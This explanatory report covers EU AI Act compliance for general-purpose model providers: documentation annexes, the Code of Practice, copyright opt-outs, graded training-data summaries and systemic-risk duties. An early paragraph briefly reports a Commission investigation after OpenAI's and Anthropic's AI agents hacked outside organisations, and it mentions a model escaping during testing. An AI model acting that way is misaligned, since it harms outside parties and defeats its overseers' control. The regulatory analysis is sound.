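The requests went to a biased sample of providers, though. Virkkunen said that the safety questions had not gone to every provider, because the Commission was already in close contact with some. The copyright questions went to developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal enquiries. A developer with good relations with the AI Office was less likely to receive a request, so the lack of one is not evidence that a company falls outside the Act.

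Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. Each recipient, but not the public, could therefore tell from its letter roughly how the AI Office had classed it.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since been publicly named. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. In November, according to Uuk's summary of a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, a Commission spokesperson described further questions to both companies. These questions show that the Commission regards the companies as answerable under the model rules, but not that it has found a breach. Euronews also noted doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes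 during testing.

The table lists the main evidence for the better-known developers. For Meta, this is the training figure the company published for Llama 3.1 405B.

| Developer | Code of Practice | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed in full | Training-data summary; questions from the Commission about safety incidents |
| Anthropic | Signed in full | Training-data summaries; questions from the Commission about safety incidents |
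| Google | Signed in full | Training-data summaries for the Gemini and Gemma families |
| Microsoft | Signed in full | Training-data summary |
| Mistral AI | Signed in full | Separate training-data summaries for its models |
| Amazon | Signed in full | Sells its own Nova models |
| IBM | Signed in full | Sells its own Granite models |
| xAI | Signed the safety and security chapter only | Training-data summary; Commission statement about its remaining duties |
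| Meta | Refused | Its own training figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| MiniMax | Not on the list | Training-data summary |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | Not on the list | Recent models, but AIAL found no summary |

### Counts and forecasts

There are few public estimates of how many companies have a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and they soon go out of date. In April 2025, artificialintelligenceact.eu estimated in a footnote that there were 11 such providers worldwide, but it did not name them or give a method.

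Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the months after April 2026, but this does not give the number of companies, since one developer can have several models. A worldwide count also does not show which companies have placed a model on the EU market. There are probably more than 11 providers by now, because training runs have grown so quickly, but it would be unwise to quote a precise number.

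Press forecasts from just before the duties began correctly identified the biggest developers. In July 2025, The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* named Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral as developers whose models the new rules would cover. Four of the five had signed the Code in full by 4 August. Meta refused but remained subject to the Act. Jackson also identified the right companies, expecting the safety chapter to apply to ChatGPT, Llama and Gemini.

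These short lists were only examples and gave little idea of how many companies would be involved. They left out Amazon, Microsoft, xAI and every Chinese developer. The April 2025 post by artificialintelligenceact.eu also concluded from the draft guidelines that European companies building on other developers' models were unlikely to need the Code. That may well have been legally correct, but companies such as Fastweb, whose main business is not AI models, signed the Code within months.

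### One company in several roles

Microsoft, Amazon and Google each develop models, sell products that contain models and use AI in their own work, so each is a model provider, a system provider and a deployer at the same time. A company's status as a model provider therefore does not determine all its duties for the products it sells.

Google is the model provider for Gemini. It also offers the Gemini chatbot to the public, which makes it the provider of that system. It has signed the Code of Practice as a model provider and the system providers' section of the code on AI-generated content. When its own staff use an AI system at work, Google is a deployer.

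Microsoft has signed the same two codes, but its Copilot assistant relies heavily on OpenAI's models. Microsoft is a downstream provider for Copilot, and OpenAI has the duties for the models it supplied. Microsoft has those duties for the models it trains and releases itself.

Amazon is the model provider for its own Nova models and the system provider for its assistant, Alexa. It also sells cloud access to other developers' models, including Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic would normally remain the provider of Claude even when the customer's contract and invoice come from Amazon.

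Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice for models, but the European Commission names it among the companies that signed the section for system providers in the code on AI-generated content. As a system provider, Meta can therefore rely on a code for labelling AI-generated content, but as a model provider it has to satisfy the AI Office by other means.

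## The technical file a model provider keeps and what it must pass to customers

A model provider must document every general-purpose AI (GPAI) model it places on the EU market, both for the authorities and for the companies that build on it. The European Commission's *Article 53* text separates these duties. Under Article 53(1)(a), the provider must draw up a technical file, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Under Article 53(1)(b), it must make a second set of information available to downstream providers. The same article also requires a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

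### What the two annexes require

Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the technical file (*Annex XI*, Future of Life Institute text). The file must include a general description of the model, covering its intended tasks, the kinds of AI system it suits, its acceptable use policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters, inputs and outputs, and licence. The provider must also explain how it designed and trained the model, where the data came from, how it checked for unsuitable data and bias, and how much compute, time and energy the training took. The detail required depends on "the size and risk profile of the model", so a small model can have a shorter file. For a model with systemic risk, the provider must also describe its evaluation methods and results, any adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and how the software components fit together.

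The European Commission's *Annex XII* text sets out a shorter list for downstream providers. It repeats the general description and adds practical details, such as the maximum size of inputs and outputs, the software versions needed and the tools for building the model into a product. The model provider only has to give the data's type, origin and curation methods, such as cleaning and filtering. Only Annex XI covers training compute, energy use, design choices and methods for detecting bias.

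But Annex XII is only a minimum. Article 53 also requires the information to give downstream providers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and to enable them to comply with the Act. A model provider could cover every item in Annex XII and still fall short. Suppose the lab in San Francisco knows that its model often misreads French CVs. No item in the annex covers weaknesses, but the Dublin firm building a hiring tool on the model could hardly understand its limitations without knowing about this one.

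The Commission can amend both annexes by delegated act as the technology develops.

### The Model Documentation Form

The Code of Practice combines the two lists in its *Model Documentation Form*. Signatories must document everything in the Form by the time they place a model on the market, though they may use a different layout. Crosses in the Form show who may receive each item.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
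|---|---|---|---|
| Names of provider and model, release dates, any earlier model it derives from | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General description of the architecture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Design specifications of the model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of parameters | At least two significant figures | Range | Range |
| Types of input and output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum input size | Yes | No | Yes |
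| Licence | Link or copy | Link or copy | Type of licence |
| Acceptable use policy, intended or restricted uses, suitable kinds of AI system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tools, hardware and software needed for integration | No | No | Yes |
| Training process and reasons for key choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Type, origin and curation of data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | No |
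| Checks for unsuitable data and for bias | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | No |
| Training time | Number of days | Range | No |
| Training compute | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Energy used for training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compute used to run the model on a sample task | Yes | Yes | No |

Meta has not signed the Code, but its Llama 3.1 405B illustrates the rounding. For training compute, the AI Office would see 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a national authority would see 10^25, and a downstream provider would see nothing. For model size, the AI Office would see 405 billion parameters, and the other two would see "100B–500B". The compute figure matters to a customer that plans to train a model further, because the Commission uses it to decide whether the customer has become a model provider itself.

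Annex XII seems to require more than a range for parameters, since it refers to the "number of parameters". A downstream provider could argue that it is entitled to the number itself, but the Commission has accepted the Code as an adequate way to comply.

At the recommended lengths, the written answers for downstream providers total about 1,100 words, and those for the AI Office about 2,700. Only 300 of the 1,100 words are about data, and they cover how the model provider processed it. For the data's origin, the model provider just ticks boxes such as "web crawling" or "user data".

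The Form also has no field for evaluation results, although Article 53(1)(a) requires them in the technical file. The Code's safety chapter covers these results for models with systemic risk. The maker of an ordinary GPAI model should keep its results with the Form, and a customer that wants to see them will probably have to ask.

### Deadlines, retention and trade secrets

The Code's transparency chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, requires signatories to publish contact details that the AI Office and downstream providers can use to request information. The AI Office sets a deadline in each request. National authorities request information through the AI Office and may obtain only what they strictly need for their supervisory work. This mainly applies when an authority is checking a high-risk system built on another company's model, such as the Dublin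 firm's hiring tool.

Downstream providers can also ask for more information than the Form contains if they need it to understand the model or comply with the Act. A signatory must answer within a reasonable time, and within 14 days unless circumstances are exceptional. Article 53 itself has no such deadline. xAI did not sign the transparency chapter, so a firm that builds on Grok has the same right to adequate information but cannot hold xAI to the 14-day deadline.

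A signatory that updates its documentation must keep the earlier versions until 10 years after it placed the model on the market. A regulator investigating a hiring tool years later can then see what the lab had recorded when the tool's maker chose the model.

The AI Office and national authorities must keep the information confidential under Article 78 and secure it against cyberattacks. Disclosure to customers is riskier for the lab, because some of them may also be competitors. Article 53 therefore protects intellectual property and trade secrets when a lab informs downstream providers, but it doesn't cover cases where a customer needs a secret to comply. A lab would probably have a weak case for withholding an item in Annex XII, which is a legal minimum, and a stronger one for refusing extra details such as the exact mix of its training data.

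### The authorised representative

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the written mandate that a non-EU lab gives its authorised representative must empower the representative to:

- verify that the lab has drawn up the technical file and met its other duties as a model provider, including any for systemic risk;
- keep a copy of the file available to the authorities for 10 years after the model's release on the EU market;
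- give the AI Office the documents it needs to check compliance, after a reasoned request;
- cooperate with the authorities in any action on the model, including when it is part of another company's AI system.

The AI Office can address the representative as well as the lab, or instead of it. A representative that has reason to believe the lab is breaching the Act must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. The lab chooses the representative and presumably pays it, so it is uncertain how readily a representative would report the lab.

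These tasks all concern the authorities. Article 54 does not require a representative to give customers information, so the Dublin firm still has to get it from the lab.

### What OpenAI and Google offer customers

OpenAI publishes some of the relevant information and supplies the rest on request. Its help page *EU AI Act* directs customers to its usage policies, training-data summaries and system cards, which report on a model's abilities and safety tests. Customers can request the "relevant EU AI Act model documentation" through the form *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry*, which also takes copyright complaints.

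Google similarly has an *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact* page, where visitors choose whether they are writing on behalf of the AI Office, a national authority or a downstream provider, and can then ask about the information in the Model Documentation Form. Google Cloud's separate *EU AI Act* page for business customers has only general information about the law.

Public documents overlap with Annex XII but don't replace it. OpenAI's usage policies cover acceptable uses, and its training-data summaries cover some of the information on data. A developer can normally find input limits and integration instructions in a lab's ordinary technical documentation. The Dublin firm can learn more about a model's weaknesses from a system card than from anything Annex XII requires, but the card may leave out the model's size or how the lab filtered the data.

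Both companies' contact pages fit the Code's requirement to publish a route for requests. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that model providers must make the downstream documentation available "proactively", and a note on the Form says the same. Waiting for each customer to find and fill in a web form would be hard to reconcile with that. OpenAI and Google may also send the documents to their business customers unprompted and keep the web forms mainly as a backup.

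Customers that use a model through a cloud host may have to look beyond the host for its documentation. IONOS, a German cloud company that hosts open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), tells its customers that the Article 53 duties rest with the models' developers. If a model qualifies for the open-source exemption, there may be no Annex XII file, and the customer then has to rely on what the developer has published.

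### Measured gaps in public documentation

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed recent measurement of what AI companies disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure about their main models, from data sources and energy use to policies for users. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index. The researchers collected the information on the other six, including Anthropic and Mistral, partly with AI agents whose findings they checked by hand.

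The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

The companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and how people use the models and with what effects. They disclosed more about tests of capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. This matters to a customer that chooses a model by its test results, because a model can score well on questions that were in its training data.

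The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but this exaggerates the decline in transparency. The 2025 edition changed many of the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Every company in the 2024 index had submitted its own report, and companies that do so tend to score higher. Still, some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

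The index does not measure compliance with Annex XII. A lab can give customers a document in confidence and score nothing for it, and many of the indicators, such as a model's economic effects, have no equivalent in the annex. The models were also too old for the index to test the Act. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the 13, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. All came out before August 2025, so any that were already on the EU market have until August 2027 to comply.

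Signatories of the Code scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher than the rest and took the top three places. Business customers may be able to get information from a developer by asking for it before they buy.

Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI overall, but OpenAI disclosed two things that Anthropic didn't: its rewards for people who report flaws and its policy on keeping and deleting data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* also found it unclear which products Anthropic collected user data from for training, and whether they went beyond the consumer chatbot. The Form wouldn't settle this either, because it has only one box for "user data".

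### What the maker of a hiring tool still lacks

*Governance-as-Code* (2026) explains that a downstream provider relies on the model provider's documents for the model itself and documents only the parts it controls, such as data for further training or a collection of documents that the system searches. For a high-risk system, however, it must also show that the finished product meets the Act's requirements, and some of the evidence may be inside the model.

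In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) examined this problem with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Their example is a recruitment system that uses another company's model, without further training, to read CVs, score applicants and produce a shortlist. For each legal requirement, they wrote questions that the system's provider should be able to answer and listed the evidence it could collect. One question is whether the provider can see how the whole score is computed, including the parts computed by outside components.

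With a closed model, the provider can answer some of the questions through its own tests. It can submit CVs that differ only in details suggesting an applicant's background, or remove a qualification and see how the score changes. These tests can show that the tool treats some applicants differently, but the provider may not be able to explain why without examining the model's internal calculations, which it can do with an open model.

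Punzi and colleagues conclude that Annex XII is too general for this work and that the Code does little to help. They base this on legal analysis and did not measure how much information any lab supplies. They call Annex XII a strict subset of Annex XI, but some details, such as software versions and maximum input sizes, appear only in Annex XII. Their main point still holds, because under the Form, the lab's methods for detecting bias in the training data go only to the authorities, and the Dublin firm has to assess its hiring tool for bias without them.

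The firm could use its right to ask for additional information. It would have a good argument, because Article 53 requires the lab to provide information that enables the firm to comply. But the lab could reply that the details are trade secrets or that the firm can test the tool itself. No court has decided how much the lab must disclose.

A contract could settle the question in advance. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. The AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms, but Punzi and colleagues report that it had not published any as of November 2026. They mention other templates, including clauses for public buyers drafted with the Commission's support. A small software firm may still have trouble getting a large lab to accept such terms. OpenAI tells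 customers on its help page that they are responsible for their own compliance.

### Why a company that only uses a product has no claim

Under Article 53(1)(b), the lab must make the Annex XII file available to "providers of AI systems who intend to integrate" the model into their systems. A company that only uses a finished product is a deployer and has no right to the file under the Act, even if it buys directly from the lab. This rules out the bank in Frankfurt, even if it has 10,000 licences for the lab's chatbot. A three-person start-up that plans to build an app on the same model is entitled to the file, and it can ask before it signs a contract because the duty covers providers who "intend" to integrate the model.

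The European Commission's *Recital 101* text bases the duty to share information on the needs of companies that integrate the model into their products. A deployer neither integrates the model nor prepares the product's technical documentation.

A deployer needs to know how the finished system behaves, and for a high-risk system, the system's provider supplies that information. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, the Dublin firm will have to give the bank instructions for use along with the hiring tool. These should be more useful to the bank than the lab's file, since the same model can behave quite differently with the Dublin firm's prompts and scoring rules. The Act requires no equivalent instructions for a chatbot that drafts letters, so the bank has to rely on public documents and whatever information it can negotiate.

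The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) applies the same distinction, requiring anyone who complains about a model provider to explain why they qualify as a downstream provider. The bank would qualify if it built its own applicant-ranking tool on the lab's API, and it could then also request the Annex XII information.

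## Copyright policy and the public summary of training data

Article 53 also gives model providers two duties towards the public and rights holders, such as authors, publishers and musicians. Providers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law (Article 53(1)(c)) and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train each model (Article 53(1)(d)). Both duties also apply to open-source developers.

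### Text and data mining and the opt-out

Text and data mining is the automated analysis of large amounts of text or other data to find patterns. Anyone who mines a web page has to copy it first, and copying a protected work normally requires the rights holder's permission. Under an exception in Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, a company may copy works it can lawfully access in order to mine them, even for profit, unless the rights holder has opted out by expressly reserving that use. Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions have a separate exception for scientific research, which rights holders cannot opt out of.

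For content on the open web, rights holders should make the reservation machine-readable, so that a crawler (a program that collects web pages) can detect it. The usual method is robots.txt, a small file on a website with instructions for crawlers. A newspaper that wants to keep its articles out of OpenAI's models can block GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, and leave its pages open to search engines. But it has to know crawlers' names to block them selectively.

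Robots.txt also applies to websites rather than individual works. A photographer whose pictures appear in an online magazine cannot edit the magazine's file, and the owner of a site of pirated novels has no reason to block crawlers. Adding a new entry also does not remove pages from an already trained model.

In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief financed by Meta, Biga (2026) defends the opt-out as a compromise between unrestricted mining and requiring a licence for every work. Biga accepts that it will work only with clear criteria and standardised, machine-readable reservations, and also points out that copyright still applies to what a trained model generates. That helps a songwriter when a chatbot repeats their lyrics, but not when a developer uses their songs only for training.

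A provider's copyright policy must cover how it identifies and respects copyright holders' opt-outs, including through state-of-the-art technology. According to recital 106 of the AI Act, this applies wherever the provider trained the model, so a San Francisco lab that trained its model in Texas would still have to respect European opt-outs. But copyright law normally applies country by country, and a recital has less legal force than an article, so a provider might contest this.

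### What signatories commit to in the copyright chapter

The Act gives little detail about what the policy should contain, but the Code of Practice gives more. Signatories of its copyright chapter must set out their policy in a single document and make named people or teams responsible for it. The chapter encourages them to publish a summary, but they can keep the full text private.

Most of the commitments concern crawlers. Signatories must not bypass paywalls or other technical barriers. They must exclude from crawling any websites that courts or public authorities in the EU or European Economic Area have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers. They must also obey robots.txt and other widely used machine-readable opt-outs, and publish information about their crawlers. Companies that run a search engine are encouraged to make sure a site's opt-out from training doesn't harm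 its place in the search index, which matters most for Google.

These rules cover crawling by the signatory or on its behalf. They do much less to regulate datasets compiled by others, which are a large source of training text.

Signatories must also take proportionate technical measures to stop their models from reproducing protected training content unlawfully, and must forbid infringing uses in their terms. They must give rights holders an electronic contact point for complaints. They must handle well-founded complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, but the chapter sets no specific deadline.

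Anthropic says that its crawler, ClaudeBot, respects robots.txt and does not access password-protected pages or bypass CAPTCHAs. OpenAI says much the same about its crawler, GPTBot, in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). In describing how it screens out pirate sites, OpenAI cites a list from the US Trade Representative, whereas the Code refers to the findings of European courts and authorities. Publishers can check their server logs for visits by a declared crawler, but they cannot see what a developer does with pages it obtained in other ways.

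### The Commission's template

Providers must write the public summary using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The Commission published it on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty took effect. The summary must cover all data used in training, from pre-training to fine-tuning, whether or not copyright protects it. It need not cover documents that a finished system looks up while answering a question, unless the model learns from them.

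| Part of the template | What the developer must disclose | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Provider, model and release date; types of data, with a size range for each; languages; latest collection date | Exact sizes and the mix of sources |
| Public datasets | Name of and link to each "large" dataset; general description of the rest | Names of smaller datasets |
| Licensed data | Whether it has commercial licences from rights holders, and for which types of data | Names of licensors, works and amounts |
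| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known; otherwise a general description | Names that are not publicly known |
| Scraped data | Crawlers, their purposes and behaviour, dates, kinds of website, top 10% of domains | The other 90% of domains; individual pages and works |
| User data | Whether it used conversations with the model or data from its other products, and which products | Amount of data |
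| Synthetic data | Names of the GPAI models on the market that generated it; information about any other models used | Amount of data |
| Other sources | Description of, for example, digitised books or data made by paid workers | Names of suppliers |
| Processing | Measures to respect opt-outs and remove illegal content | Technical details of the filters |

The size ranges are broad. For text, the developer ticks a box for less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The top of the middle range is 10,000 times the bottom.

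A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the developer used. A developer whose public text datasets total 10 trillion tokens must name each one that has more than 300 billion.

For scraped data, the developer ranks domains (such as example.com) by how much content it took from each, and lists the top 10%. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. In *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that it was unclear whether to rank the domains separately for text, images and video or all together, and how to measure the amount of content. Because video files are so large, a single ranking by file size could push newspapers out of the top 10%.

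The treatment of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use, leaves a bigger gap. The Commission classes it as a public dataset, so developers do not have to include its pages in their list of scraped domains. A newspaper might be missing from the list even though a developer trained on thousands of its articles. To find out more, the newspaper would at least need to know which of the archive's many snapshots the developer used.

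The developer must publish the summary on its website by the time the model reaches the EU market, and wherever it distributes the model publicly. If it trains the model further on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. For models released before August 2025, which have a later deadline, developers can leave gaps if they explain why the information is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve.

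### From single paragraphs to 80 summaries

For most of the first year, the largest developers published no summaries using the template. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reproduced everything that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had disclosed about the training data for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large 3. Each disclosure was a short passage, a single sentence in OpenAI's case, that named broad types of data, such as public information from the internet and data from partners.

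Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz report that Google and OpenAI told Euractiv in January 2026 that they were still working out what the rules required, and that Mistral did not answer. A dataset that Maynard compiled in July still had no completed template from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI.

Many summaries appeared shortly before the Commission gained the power to impose fines on 2 August. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July. At least the GPT-5.5 summary had an earlier version, from June. But in late August, as the Commission was sending out its questions about copyright, Euractiv reported that many developers had given little or no information.

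The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) had found 39 summaries by 7 August, and its *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80 by 2 December. The lab has now found summaries from three Chinese developers besides MiniMax: DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance. Meta refused to sign the Code but has published summaries for three of its Muse models.

The researchers also list 46 models that they think should have a summary but for which they found none. Google has the most, with 14, followed by Anthropic with six. IBM and Writer, two of the three best performers in the 2025 transparency index described earlier, both have models on the list, and the researchers found no summary from either company.

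The count of 46 is preliminary, and some of the models may not need a separate summary yet. For instance, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, but if it came from the same pre-training run as Claude Opus 4, which was already on sale, its summary may not be due until August 2027. The true number could also be higher, because the researchers may have searched more thoroughly among companies that signed the Code. All 13 companies on the list have signed it in full, and the list includes no Chinese models.

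### How the developers compare

The grades on the AI Accountability Lab's page come from a method that Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz first tried on five documents in January 2026 (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They broke the template into 242 questions, such as whether the developer gives a contact address or a link to each dataset. One researcher marked each answer sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and another checked the marks. The answers produced one score for transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) and another for usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act on it), with important questions counting for more.

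In that first test, Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Models from Hugging Face, Bria AI and the Polish project SpeakLeash scored between 71% and 95%. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% for transparency and 25% for usefulness. Its document resembled the template but lacked whole sections, and Microsoft answered a question about training on public data by saying it follows the laws on personal information. The researchers weren't sure that Microsoft had meant the document as the summary the law requires.

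*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) argued that if small open-source teams could complete the template, well-funded labs could too. This is persuasive on cost, but small teams often have simpler data to describe, and Bria AI had trained its model only on licensed material, for which the template requires very little.

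The AI Accountability Lab has now graded 64 summaries. The table lists one or two from each of the better-known developers, with two leading open-source projects for comparison.

| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite | C+ | C+ |
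| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Microsoft | MAI Code 1.1 Flash | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | D | F |

A summary with a low grade may still be lawful, because the researchers treat optional fields as compulsory to reward developers that volunteer more, and they set the weights using their own judgement. They have no access to the training data, so they can't tell whether a well-written summary is accurate.

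Missing compulsory information is better evidence of a problem than the grades are. In August, AIAL reported that no developer had named the websites it crawled. Most mentioned Common Crawl without saying which version they had used. Mistral did not name its crawler, so publishers cannot block it by name. AIAL also criticised vague wording, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content, and noted that xAI did not mention removing child sexual abuse material from Grok's training data.

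The GPT-6 Astra summary, which came out a month later, has some of the same gaps. OpenAI ticked the highest size range for text, images, audio and video. It named its crawler and three of its own models that had generated synthetic data. The only public dataset it named was Common Crawl, and it did not specify a version. The template requires a list of the top 10% of domains, but OpenAI gave categories such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals".

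The template also has a yes-or-no question about commercial licences from rights holders. OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and ticked it. It explained that its partnerships may include the right to display a partner's content, access to non-public archives, or both. A publisher can't tell from this whether OpenAI paid anyone for a licence to train on their work. OpenAI also gave the period of crawling as roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but did not explain why it starts before the company was founded in 2015.

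A summary's quality can be uneven in ways that a single grade doesn't show. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) assessment, based on the June version, gave OpenAI 93% for transparency about synthetic and other data but only 8% for the usefulness of its information on public datasets, which is likely to matter more to rights holders.

### Rights holders, trade secrets and the Commission's balance

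The European Federation of Journalists says the summary could have helped rights holders prove that developers had taken their work, but the finished template reveals too little. It objects to the 10% limit and says companies can avoid disclosure by invoking trade secrets. The website of a local newspaper or freelance illustrator may well be among the 90% of domains that developers do not have to list. Even when a domain is listed, rights holders can tell only that the developer used something from the site, not which works.

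Open Future, which had proposed exact figures for the size and composition of datasets, criticises the broad size ranges in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*. In *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, the lawyers Scannell, Moore and Keaveny (2025) similarly describe the result as "transparency in aggregate rather than precision in detail".

Developers reply that their choice of data is a trade secret. Google raised this concern when it signed the Code. Rivals can buy the same chips and read the same research, so much of a developer's advantage may lie in which data it uses and in what proportions. A detailed list would also help anyone preparing a lawsuit, so developers have reason to resist publishing one even where little is secret.

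In its notice, the European Commission says it balanced these interests by requiring more detail for some sources than for others. It requires the least for licensed data, because rights holders already know about the contracts they signed. It requires more for public datasets, which are not secret. For scraped data, it chose a partial list of domains and decided that a list of works would go beyond a "summary". The AI Office will check whether a developer has completed the template properly, but not whether it used a particular book or song. A rights holder who wants to prove that has to use ordinary copyright remedies.

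The template has no general exemption for trade secrets, so the journalists' federation overstates its second point. The Commission already took secrecy into account when it decided what to require, and the template has no option that allows a developer to leave out the domain list.

Open Future also doubts that the domain lists would reveal much of commercial value. It suspects that all the major developers train on roughly the same public web, so their lists would be nearly identical. Nobody can test this while the lists remain unpublished. But the lists rank domains by how much content a developer scraped, and do not show how the developer filtered that content or how often it repeated the content in training. The trade-secret argument is therefore much stronger for the exact mix of data, which the Commission lets developers keep private, than for the names of websites.

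For domains outside the top 10%, the Commission recommends but does not require that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular site and used its content. These answers would solve much of the illustrator's problem without a longer published list.

### What customers can learn from a developer's summary

A company that uses a model or builds a product on it, without modifying the model, does not have to publish a summary of the model's training data. A company that modifies a model heavily enough to become a provider itself must publish a summary, but only of the data it used for the modification.

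Customers can still use the developer's summary, which, unlike the Annex XII file, is available to deployers such as the bank in Frankfurt. The Commission expects companies that build on a model to use the summary to judge how diverse the training data is. The Dublin firm could check whether the data covers the languages of the CVs its hiring tool will read, but it may not learn much. OpenAI says only that GPT-6 Astra's data has "substantial representation across EU official languages", which doesn't tell the firm how well the data covers Irish or Maltese.

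The bank could check the section on user data to see whether the lab trains on conversations with its products. OpenAI says it may use people's interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to their settings and opt-outs. The bank would still have to check its contract and account settings to find out what happens to its own prompts.

Both companies might also worry that the model will reproduce copyrighted text. They can learn from the summary how the developer says it handles opt-outs and pirate sites, but not how often the model repeats its training data. They would need test results to learn that, and a contract in which the developer agrees to cover the cost of a claim.

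## Extra duties for the most advanced models

A developer whose model poses systemic risk keeps all the duties described so far and takes on four more. Article 55, in the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* page, requires the developer to:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
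- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
- track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The Act limits the term "systemic risk" to risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the products built on a model. A hiring tool that misreads French CVs can do serious harm, but a much weaker model could cause the same harm, so the rules for high-risk systems fit it better. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon is a clearer case of systemic risk.

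The duties start long before release. The Commission considers a model's life to begin when its large pre-training run starts, and expects developers to assess systemic risk continuously from then on, according to guidelines quoted in *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models.

The ten commitments in the Code of Practice's safety and security chapter explain how to meet these duties, which Article 55 does not. The chapter is on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. Signatories can rely on the chapter until a European harmonised standard is available. Following such a standard would give developers a presumption of conformity, which following the Code does not.

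### The safety framework

A signatory first writes a safety and security framework describing how it will manage systemic risk. The framework must define risk tiers and outline the safeguards each tier will require. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. The framework also covers when the company will run quick tests during development, how it divides responsibility among staff, and any influence governments or other outsiders have on the decision to proceed.

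The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. It must review the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if, for example, a serious incident suggests that a model's risks are no longer acceptable.

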